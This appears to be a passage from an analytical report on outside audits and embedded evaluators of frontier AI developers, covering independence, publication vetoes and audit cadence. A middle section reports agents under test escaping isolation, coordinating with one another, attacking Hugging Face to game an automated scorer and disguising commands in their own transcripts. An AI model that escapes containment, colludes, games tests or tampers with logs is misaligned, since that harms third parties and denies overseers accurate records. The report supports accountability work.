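METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, based on its own evaluations and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. A reviewer advising on whether to release Opus 4.6 would not have had those months of public use to consider, and so would have needed much better evidence from Anthropic.

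Anthropic has continued to publish long risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the August 2026 edition for disclosing much that Anthropic could have kept private. But his favourable conclusion depended on the presumption that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Unlike a reader, a reviewer with access to the underlying evidence can test at least part of that presumption.

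### The review of gpt-oss

OpenAI used reviewers differently for its open-weight model gpt-oss. Its own staff first trained the model to be as dangerous as they could, to see whether a malicious user could bring it to the High threshold for hacking or biology. OpenAI thought that few organisations outside the large developers had the equipment and skill to repeat this, so it asked outsiders, including METR, to criticise the work instead.

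Over several weeks, OpenAI showed the reviewers records of its test runs and details of the training method, and collected their recommendations. It changed the final experiment in response, then published a list of the suggestions it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting others. Publishing this information is useful because readers can judge whether OpenAI ignored something important.

Having experts review a description of an experiment makes sense when the experiment is too expensive to repeat, but they can find flaws in its design more easily than mistakes in how it was carried out. OpenAI describes the reviewers' work as "confirmation of the claims", which seems too strong because they did not independently try to make the model dangerous.

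### Why METR's first review counts as AAL-1

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits. They don't explain why, but their description of that level suggests most of the reasons. The review lasted ten weeks and used limited confidential evidence, both of which fit AAL-1. An AAL-1 auditor also relies on *written representations* (statements for which the company formally takes responsibility) and on attestations about how the company trained the model, and METR's checklist served as both.

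The testing fits AAL-1 less well, because AAL-1 calls for new tests of the model and METR's account of the review describes none. METR drew on time horizons it had already measured for other purposes. However, its scrutiny of the redactions goes beyond what the description of AAL-1 includes. Three of the paper's co-authors list METR as their affiliation, so the paper's favourable classification of METR's work isn't independent. The classification still seems fair if AAL-1 is understood as a level for reviews.

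### Who approves what the public reads

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. One lets testers use their work for research and academic publications only if they first submit it for OpenAI's "review and approval in writing". It also treats the outputs of any unreleased model, and anything the tester produced by using that model, as confidential. Another, less restrictive excerpt lets researchers publish results from the publicly available version of a model and lifts confidentiality after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret. A third clause makes the agreement's own terms confidential, so a tester bound by it could not simply publish the contract to show how much freedom it had.

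These illustrative excerpts come from several agreements, so they do not show what any particular tester signed. They also do not limit the grounds for refusing approval. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy review could be a problem, since a company that dislikes a finding will often believe it is inaccurate.

METR noted in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text, and it repeated the notice in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the later report, METR explained that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would cover only confidential information and intellectual property. METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review, and it was free to publish anything that depended only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to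 block conclusions about risk that drew on non-public material, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

Anthropic had similar power. It reviewed METR's 2025 text before publication and made no changes. METR reports that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the 2026 review of the section on automated research, but neither did so nor removed anything. METR wants such rights limited in future to redacting sensitive information. Throughout the 2026 review, Anthropic let METR say publicly that the work was under way. This made the veto less useful for hiding a bad result, because outsiders could have asked why the review never appeared.

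A record without any blocked publications is encouraging, but the rights may still have had an effect. An evaluator may leave a sentence out of the first draft because they expect it to cause trouble, and the public might not hear about a report that a company blocked entirely.

There is much less to compare for the other developers. Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that Google DeepMind typically did not name its outside testers, and that Meta and xAI used outside assessment less consistently than OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations. METR carried out 12 of them in partnership with a developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, most recently Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It carried out the other three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without company involvement. xAI has given METR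 access to its models, but none of them appears in the list.

This record covers a single evaluator, so it doesn't show that Google DeepMind or Meta lacks outside testers. Naming the tester is still useful because anyone who doubts OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol can read METR's, including the awkward results about cheating.

### Sorting the entries

The table applies the definition of a frontier AI audit to the work described above. All of this work involved outsiders, so the table covers only the definition's other three conditions.

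| Work | Verifies the company's claims? | Judges against a standard? | Uses confidential access? | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Only indirectly | OpenAI's Critical threshold | Yes | Outside evaluation |
| Biology experts on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent | One claim, by expert opinion | No | Yes, helpful-only models | Outside evaluation |
| Outside review of gpt-oss | One risk estimate, without repeating the experiment | OpenAI's High threshold | Yes | Review |
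| METR on Anthropic's 2025 report | Partly, mainly through questions | No | Yes | Review |
| METR on Anthropic's 2026 reports | Partly, mainly through questions | No | Yes | Review |
| A card that mentions an unnamed tester and gives no method | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Too thin to classify |

None of the entries is an audit in the strict sense. METR's reviews of Anthropic come closest, because METR examined specific claims, used confidential evidence and explained where the argument was weak. However, it judged whether Anthropic's reasoning was sound, not whether the company had followed its safety framework, the law or good industry practice. It also had to accept many of Anthropic's factual statements. For a review like the one in 2025 to be an audit, METR would have needed to compare the checklist with the training records, interview many employees rather than one, and measure the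 company's conduct against a written standard.

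## Reviews after incidents and evaluators working inside companies

An outside review can be out of date by the time it is published. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026, and METR published its reviews of two sections on 20 October and 5 November. By then METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. A customer reading the November review would have had to guess how much of it still applied.

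### How often to look again

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to reassess each part of a company about as often as that part changes. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review at regular intervals is enough. A new release or a serious incident should trigger its own review. Software should continuously monitor anything that can change from day to day, such as the settings of a released system.

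A simple model shows why no single schedule fits everything. Suppose that changes big enough to overturn a finding arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance that the finding still holds after *t* years is

e^(−λ*t*).

An auditor who wants to keep this chance at 80% or more must look again within 0.22/λ years. If a company makes an important change to its governance once every four years, the auditor should return about every eleven months. If it makes an important change to its product's settings once a week, the auditor should return about every day and a half. No team of people could repeat the review that often, so software has to check the settings.

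Companies schedule their releases and training runs, so an auditor can tie a review to each one. Training runs need their own reviews because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. For this reason, METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk.

Even a well-timed test can miss the last change before a release. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and that, in its own red-teaming, the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak the company had verified. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AISI could not properly test that version, so customers had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

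### When a conclusion expires

Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with *validity conditions*, the facts that must stay true for the finding to hold. When a key condition fails, the finding should lapse automatically. For the imaginary company's chatbot, an auditor might write that the finding holds as long as:

- the servers run the weights that the auditor examined;
- the filter reads every conversation;
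- the model has no tools except web search;
- the model has not been involved in a serious incident.

Software could check the first three conditions, but the last depends on the company noticing an incident and admitting to it. Automatic expiry is useful because a company has little reason to announce that its favourable report no longer applies.

Nobody has settled how large a change must be to void an audit's conclusion. If every change counted, an audit of a product updated weekly would never stay valid for more than a week. If only changes the company considered important counted, the company would decide when its own audit expired. The amount of code or data changed is also a poor guide, because one new sentence in a model's system prompt could weaken its refusals, while further training might alter every weight and barely affect its behavior.

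Measuring the behaviour seems more promising. Suppose the audited chatbot wrongly answers 1% of dangerous requests, and the auditor sends it the same 300 secret requests after every update. An unchanged system would fail about three of them, and one three times worse about nine. If the finding lapsed at seven or more failures, the worse system would trigger a lapse about 80% of the time and the unchanged one about 3% of the time. With weekly updates, a company would get one or two false alarms a year, which it could probably tolerate.

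This rule has gaps. A system that had become only twice as bad would pass about 60% of the time. The threshold also has to be set relative to the version the auditor examined, because a long series of small declines could pass if each update only had to resemble the previous one. Old requests also can't test a new ability, so if the company let the chatbot run programs, the finding should probably lapse whatever the score.

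### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The review that followed is the best-documented review prompted by an incident.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was running internal tests of the models' hacking ability, with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

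In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what OpenAI's agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research and was under contract to METR. On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep apart. An unintended flaw made some agents' exercises impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents noticed traces of one another in a shared service and set up a message board there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

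The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They hoped to get the scorer to pass them on unsolvable exercises, and they believed it would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not implemented that check, and without it the agents could have cheated successfully. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

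On 26 June, less than two weeks before the July tests began, METR had taken some comfort from OpenAI catching the more obvious misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in those tests. If METR's report had carried validity conditions, one would surely have been that OpenAI's monitoring catches serious misbehaviour, and the attack was a good reason to re-examine that condition. The investigation that followed could not do so because OpenAI's response to the attack was outside its scope.

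### Three people and six days

The investigators first visited OpenAI from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI invited them back for two days on 5 August, after they raised questions in their first private report about how OpenAI had put the data together. They wrote in their second report that the data was incomplete, so OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts during another two-day visit on 15 August. They published on 26 August.

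The extra visits changed the findings. Until the third visit, the investigators thought that a label in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project. It was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work by sending hundreds of assignments to others. If the investigators had left after two days, they would have misunderstood who was coordinating the agents.

OpenAI shared the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning. Three people working six eight-hour days on site would have had 144 hours in total, or under seven minutes per transcript if they did nothing else, and the transcripts were extremely long. The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Greenblatt later wrote that the output of the agents they used was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's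 "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

This affects some findings more than others. The messages directly show that the agents communicated and what they planned. Counts of how many messages belonged to each project depend on an AI's classification, and Wijk and colleagues warn that their classifier was especially unreliable at telling two kinds of tampering apart. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the main coordinator, which is compatible with a true share of 15% to 49%.

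Some of the evidence was also false. The agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, an agent had disguised a command. All the disguises they found were small in scale. The true share may be higher, because investigators can count only the disguises that someone notices. METR later recommended that companies protect their logging tools as critical security infrastructure.

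The work used about $400,000 of free API credits. The credits alone fall within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for the total cost of an audit at AAL-1, the lowest level, so a review of a large incident could cost far more than a routine audit at that level.

On 28 July, the day before the first visit, METR listed what a thorough investigation would need. The table compares that list, as The Decoder reports it, with what the investigators got.

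| What METR recommended | What happened in August |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | The investigators ran some experiments but could not query the main model |
| Read complete transcripts, or have the environments needed to reconstruct events | They read about 1,300 transcripts; a small part of the activity was missing |
| Interview staff | OpenAI staff answered their questions |
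| Search the training data for similar incidents | Earlier incidents in training were out of scope |

METR also suggested removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed, which would take much longer than six days. But METR had allowed for narrower first investigations to give the public basic facts quickly, and the August report did that well.

### Questions outside the scope

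OpenAI set the dates for the investigation and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The questions covered what the agents did, how they cooperated, why they joined the attack and how they tampered with transcripts. The scope excluded the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its plans to prevent another attack. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

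The public has good outside evidence about the agents' behavior but almost none about the company's. Hugging Face presumably also wants to know whether OpenAI's new controls work. The investigation was a review rather than an audit in the strict sense.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the high-level scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private report had more than 100, so the public report paraphrases some of the others. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. Any evaluator could copy this simple safeguard, which tells readers whether the evaluators think the missing text matters, even though readers can't see it.

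A footnote about the reviewers' incentives is more troubling. In it, the reviewers write that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They say these considerations affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers should still allow for the possibility that a team without these concerns would have written a harsher report.

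*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) described technical reports from OpenAI and two independent research firms. The two firms, METR and Redwood Research, published a single joint report by Wijk and colleagues, so it counts as one investigation rather than two that reached the same conclusion.

One careful investigation also covers only a small part of the problem. California has sued OpenAI, and according to ITPro, the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The allegation suggests how many reviews a strict rule could require. TechCrunch, cited by Infobae, counts about one newly disclosed incident every two weeks since late August. The August investigation took four weeks from first visit to publication. At that rate, about two more incidents would be disclosed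 while one team investigated the first.

There therefore needs to be a rule for choosing which incidents to review. An attack on another organisation should always qualify, and so should any sign that agents tampered with their own records, because tampering weakens every other check. The company shouldn't choose alone, since it would then decide which of its failures outsiders examined.

### When an outside test causes the incident

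The Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own tests, but similar incidents have happened during evaluations by outsiders, including some run by the contractor Irregular and an AISI test in which agents acted on the live internet without permission. These incidents are harder to review because two organisations share responsibility. The evaluator builds the test environment, and the developer supplies the model, often with safeguards turned down at the evaluator's request. Each can reasonably blame the other, and a reviewer would need records from both.

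The evaluator can't credibly review its own part in an incident, for the same reason that a developer can't. The developer is a poor choice too, because it could blame the evaluator for the behaviour of the developer's own model. A third organisation would have to do the review, but the field is so small that this organisation might well be a competitor or former partner of the evaluator.

Evaluators can also have security failures, and METR disclosed two in August 2026. Attackers stole an API key for public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information in either case. The harm seems to have been small, but a similar theft from an evaluator with access to unreleased models would be much worse. Evaluators that ask developers to open their records to outsiders could reasonably open their own after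 an incident, and METR's disclosure is only a first step towards that.

### Six METR staff at Anthropic

An evaluator who already works inside a company doesn't have to wait to be invited in after an incident. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow AI progress and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

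The negotiations were difficult. Both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story. On 14 October METR proposed its own terms, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day.

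Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The arrangement excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains the last of these. Anthropic worries about leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, which is a reasonable concern since METR plans to assess OpenAI's models too. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

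Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. A public complaint from METR would embarrass Anthropic, which should discourage it from applying the categories too broadly, although readers couldn't check who was right. By contrast, METR needed OpenAI's approval for all of its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

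METR's arrangement is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological security, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report on these terms.
- Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, which they may publicly dispute.
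- Evaluators in the top tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. METR is the only one so far.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face. The tiers let Anthropic try out a new evaluator before trusting it with more. But the lowest tier gives Anthropic the veto it gave up with METR. Readers who hear that "embedded evaluators" checked the company also may not know which terms applied to a particular report. Because SecureBio studies biological risks, Anthropic has a good reason to check for dangerous details, but that would justify redactions rather than a general right of approval.

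### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of that promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise states that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

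The table compares the three arrangements with the clearest terms.

| | What evaluators can see | Which staff they can speak to | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, with three exclusions | Staff may talk to them as colleagues | Redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Code, data, training results and intermediate versions, for agreed claims, models and periods | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others | Redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
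| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety case documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research has the most ambitious task of the OpenAI assessors. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests don't bring it out, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Unlike most outside testing, the pilot would check specific safety claims against internal records.

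OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property, or because sharing it isn't technically feasible. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. Apollo will have to rely on OpenAI's good faith, because it can't judge why OpenAI withheld a document without seeing the document.

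The rules on conversations are stricter. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say that it asked and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, and a careful auditor would look for the monitor's records anyway, but Apollo can look for them only if they cover models and periods that OpenAI agreed to.

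If an employee whom OpenAI has not authorised approaches Apollo, the evaluators have to involve the company before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a serious worry is unlikely to raise it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

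Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, examining OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. It will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and the other assessors should do the same. It cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious limitation because an internal-only model was the main driver of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found the same tendencies in a similar model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get the full report, but it could not tell Hugging Face.

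METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed during the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. The review is therefore tied to a training run instead of a release. METR would set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, points to a footnote in which OpenAI says the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire's work looks least like an audit, because it will analyse the inside of models mainly to help OpenAI's researchers debug and align them, though it also plans to publish what it learns.

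### What evaluators have found from inside

Two exercises offer the best evidence so far that working inside a company helps evaluators find flaws. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing its agents. In a similar exercise that METR published in October, one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring. The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities in both exercises. Customers can't see these monitors, so nobody could have found the flaws by testing a public product.

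It is too early to judge the longer arrangements. METR's October and November reviews of Anthropic's risk report appeared after METR's new access was announced, but METR had already been reviewing such reports for a year. METR says its latest round of risk assessments ran from August to October, so much of the work was probably finished under the earlier terms. Apollo plans two reports and Transluce one, and neither pilot will end before 2027.

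### Whether this reaches AAL-2 or AAL-3

At Anthropic, METR has most of the access that AAL-2 requires, including internal documents and conversations with staff. In some respects its access goes further, because six people can follow the company's work every day rather than having to rely on samples the company chose.

Because its access excludes customer data, METR can't sample logs of customers' conversations to check that the safeguards were on, as an AAL-2 auditor would. It would need other evidence, such as technical records that contain no customer text. Its access is therefore better suited to checking claims about how Anthropic uses its own models than claims about the public product.

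The arrangement falls short of AAL-3 because Anthropic excludes the architecture and the published terms don't include monitoring of its computing power. It also falls short on the four risk categories, because METR mainly studies whether AI systems might escape human control, and its team can't be expected to assess emotional dependence on chatbots as well.

OpenAI's pilots are harder to assign to a level. Apollo's four months would be long enough for AAL-2, and its access to training records is deeper than most earlier evaluators had. But OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can interview, so those interviewed may not be representative. Transluce's six weeks fit AAL-1 better. Access alone doesn't qualify either pilot for any level. An audit reaches AAL-2 when the auditor has used the access to check claims and can defend the conclusion, and neither Apollo nor Transluce has published a conclusion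 yet.

### Whether evaluators inside a company keep their distance

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the way regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. It admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank examiner works for an authority that can give the bank orders, while METR can only publish. A bank also can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic entered into its binding agreements with METR's team voluntarily and could presumably decline to renew them.

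Evaluators who share an office with the staff they assess may start to see problems as the staff do. They hear the reasons for each shortcut, know how hard everyone is working, and may want to be liked. They are more likely to soften a report's wording, or to leave a question unasked because the answer seems obvious from inside, than to write something false. The footnote on the Hugging Face investigation shows that concern for relations with companies affected the drafting after only six days on site, and the effect would probably be stronger after six months.

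METR's record gives some grounds for optimism. In May 2026, after months of working with Anthropic, METR publicly criticised the company's staff survey and identified an inaccurate statement about it, although METR wrote that review from outside the company.

Past joint work may be a greater risk to an evaluator's independence than friendship. Apollo has worked with OpenAI to test training methods meant to stop models from scheming against their developers. It will now assess whether OpenAI's training rewards such behaviour, so a bad result could reflect badly on methods Apollo itself examined. But Apollo can do this assessment only because of that experience. The field is so small that excluding everyone who has worked with a developer would exclude most of the people who know what to look for.

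Anthropic has dealt with one side of this by separating the six METR staff from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets and keeps the collaborators from influencing the assessment. But it also stops more distant METR colleagues from checking the team's judgement against the evidence. Those colleagues would be best placed to notice if the six gradually became too trusting, but they would see only the finished report.

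Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction, and OpenAI's protocols include them. These periods would stop an evaluator from seeking a job at the company right away, but would not change how the evaluator feels about the employees they work beside. Rotating evaluators would help more. Each new evaluator would need weeks to learn the systems, so a company could replace two of six every few months instead of all six at once.

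After a serious incident, investigators from another organisation could also visit, with access to the embedded team's notes, to find out why the team missed it. The team can't easily investigate that itself.

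## Who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

Developers decide who conducts most outside evaluations of frontier AI. Anthropic, for example, gave up its veto over what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, but it still chose METR. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) distinguishes evaluations that a developer allows from those it commissions and pays for, and notes that the developer controls the terms of both.

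### The parts of independence

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) calls an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence, whether from the developer or from whoever supplies their computing power and access. Evaluators also need the means to repeat their tests and to keep working over time. When the developer selects and pays the auditor, independence depends on five conditions, any of which can fail while the others hold.

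An auditor should have no stake in the company it audits. This is difficult because many people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the audited company and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. But former employees of a private company often can't sell their shares at short notice. A company that picks its own auditor may also prefer a team of its former staff, who know its systems and are probably sympathetic to it.

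An auditor should not depend on one client. In other fields, a client typically counts as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Frontier AI has so few developers that an audit firm could hardly stay under those limits. If five developers each paid a firm the same amount and it had no other income, each would supply 20%. The firm would have to earn a quarter of its income elsewhere to bring each share down to 15%, and half to bring it down to 10%. Brundage and colleagues think that AI may need a higher limit for this reason.

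*Payment should not depend on the findings.* A contract can easily set a flat fee, but the auditor can still gain from a favourable report if it makes renewal more likely. If the fee is $500,000, and the developer renews 90% of the time after a favourable report and 50% of the time after a critical one, a critical report costs the auditor $200,000 in expected income.

*Fear of losing access* can influence an evaluator who takes no money. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that some evaluators admit they watch what they say about a company because "we want them to let us back in". Her account is second-hand, but it matches what METR and Redwood Research's investigators admitted about their report on the Hugging Face attack.

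Finally, an auditor needs *freedom to publish*. Without it, a company can mislead the public even if all its auditors are honest. Suppose a system has a serious flaw and each competent auditor has a 20% chance of missing it. If the company privately commissions four audits and publishes only a favourable one, the chance that it gets at least one is

1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%.

If a developer commissioned four audits and published only one, a public register that listed each audit before it started would show readers that the other three existed.

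### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there each had to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured the plant's pollution and reported it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants.

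About half the plants kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also sent a second team to re-measure a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the true figure was 59%. Auditors therefore passed at least 88% of the plants that exceeded the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that the auditors knew what reading their clients needed.

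The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The plants also polluted less, even though the legal limits had not changed, presumably because it had become harder for a plant that exceeded the limits to get a report saying it complied.

The Gujarat auditors already knew how to measure smoke, and they became much more accurate once accuracy no longer lost them business. People often blame weak audits on weak methods, but better tests for AI models would not fix a problem caused by auditors' incentives.

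The trial is a limited guide to auditing frontier AI. The researchers changed several things together, so the result doesn't show how well a central pool would work without random assignment or re-checking. Chimney readings are also easier to check than some AI audit findings, because a second team can measure the same chimney and get a definite answer. In an AI audit, a second team could repeat a set of attacks on a filter, but two honest auditors might disagree about whether a company's safety culture is sound. Random assignment also requires roughly interchangeable auditors, which a field of a few hundred specialists doesn't have for every kind of risk.

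### Enron, credit ratings and the 737 MAX

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, the American energy company that collapsed after a huge fraud. Brundage and colleagues report that Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was therefore reviewing work it had helped to design, and it risked losing its consulting income as well as its audit fees if it upset Enron. The need to separate auditing from advice is relevant to Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, which, according to Kalkar and colleagues, is creating a full-service evaluation practice. That practice shouldn't evaluate safeguards that Accenture's consultants helped to build.

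Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans together and paid credit rating agencies to grade the bundles. Scholl explains in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency's analyst doubted that a bundle deserved the top grade, the bank could take it to a more lenient competitor. Government certification of the agencies didn't help, because banks could still choose among the certified ones. An agency that was strict lost business immediately, while any penalty for being lenient would come years later and be too small to threaten the agency. Licensing AI auditors would have the same weakness if developers could choose among the licensed firms.

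Boeing's 737 MAX shows the risk of letting a company's own staff certify its product. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, but in internal surveys cited by Brundage and colleagues, 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. An employee can't reliably represent the public while their career is controlled by a manager who has a launch date to meet. A regulator also has to keep enough expertise to notice when its delegates are wrong.

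### What evaluators ask of developers

The AI Evaluator Forum released a standard for independent evaluations at its launch in December 2025. Its founding members include METR, Transluce, RAND, SecureBio and AVERI, so the standard, AEF-1, sets out what evaluators think they need. Brundage and colleagues and Adan and colleagues describe its main requirements:

- The evaluator can send the model open-ended queries, and ideally examine its internals.
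- The evaluator has enough time, and enough computing power to explore and repeat tests.
- The evaluator controls the scope, the methods and how the results are presented.
- Payment doesn't depend on the results, and the evaluator discloses conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.
- The report identifies the evaluator and states the scope, the limits on access and any limits on publication.

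These terms would improve many current contracts. For example, they would make it hard to defend an approval clause like the one in OpenAI's published excerpts, because an evaluator who needs the client to approve the text doesn't control how the results are presented.

But AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. Adan and colleagues point out that it assumes the evaluator already has access, so it doesn't help evaluators whom no developer has invited. As they and Brundage and colleagues describe it, the standard also lets the developer choose the evaluator, and it relies on disclosure of conflicts of interest that a stricter rule would forbid. An evaluator might disclose that one developer supplies 60% of its income and still feel pressure from depending on that developer.

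In an open letter in September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked frontier companies to use evaluators who have full editorial control and who disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio. They also asked each company to give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

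The most useful of these requests is to admit several groups. A company can pressure a single evaluator that fears losing its place, but to suppress a finding that four evaluators could see, it would have to pressure all of them at once. This works only if the groups can publish separately. The request for equal access is far from being met, and only METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close. Some signatories would get work from the arrangement they propose, but that doesn't make it a bad proposal.

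### Cooling-off periods and other limits on people

Rules for organisations don't address the conflict of interest of an individual auditor who hopes to work for the client next year. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods, which are already standard in financial and information security auditing, and public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes.

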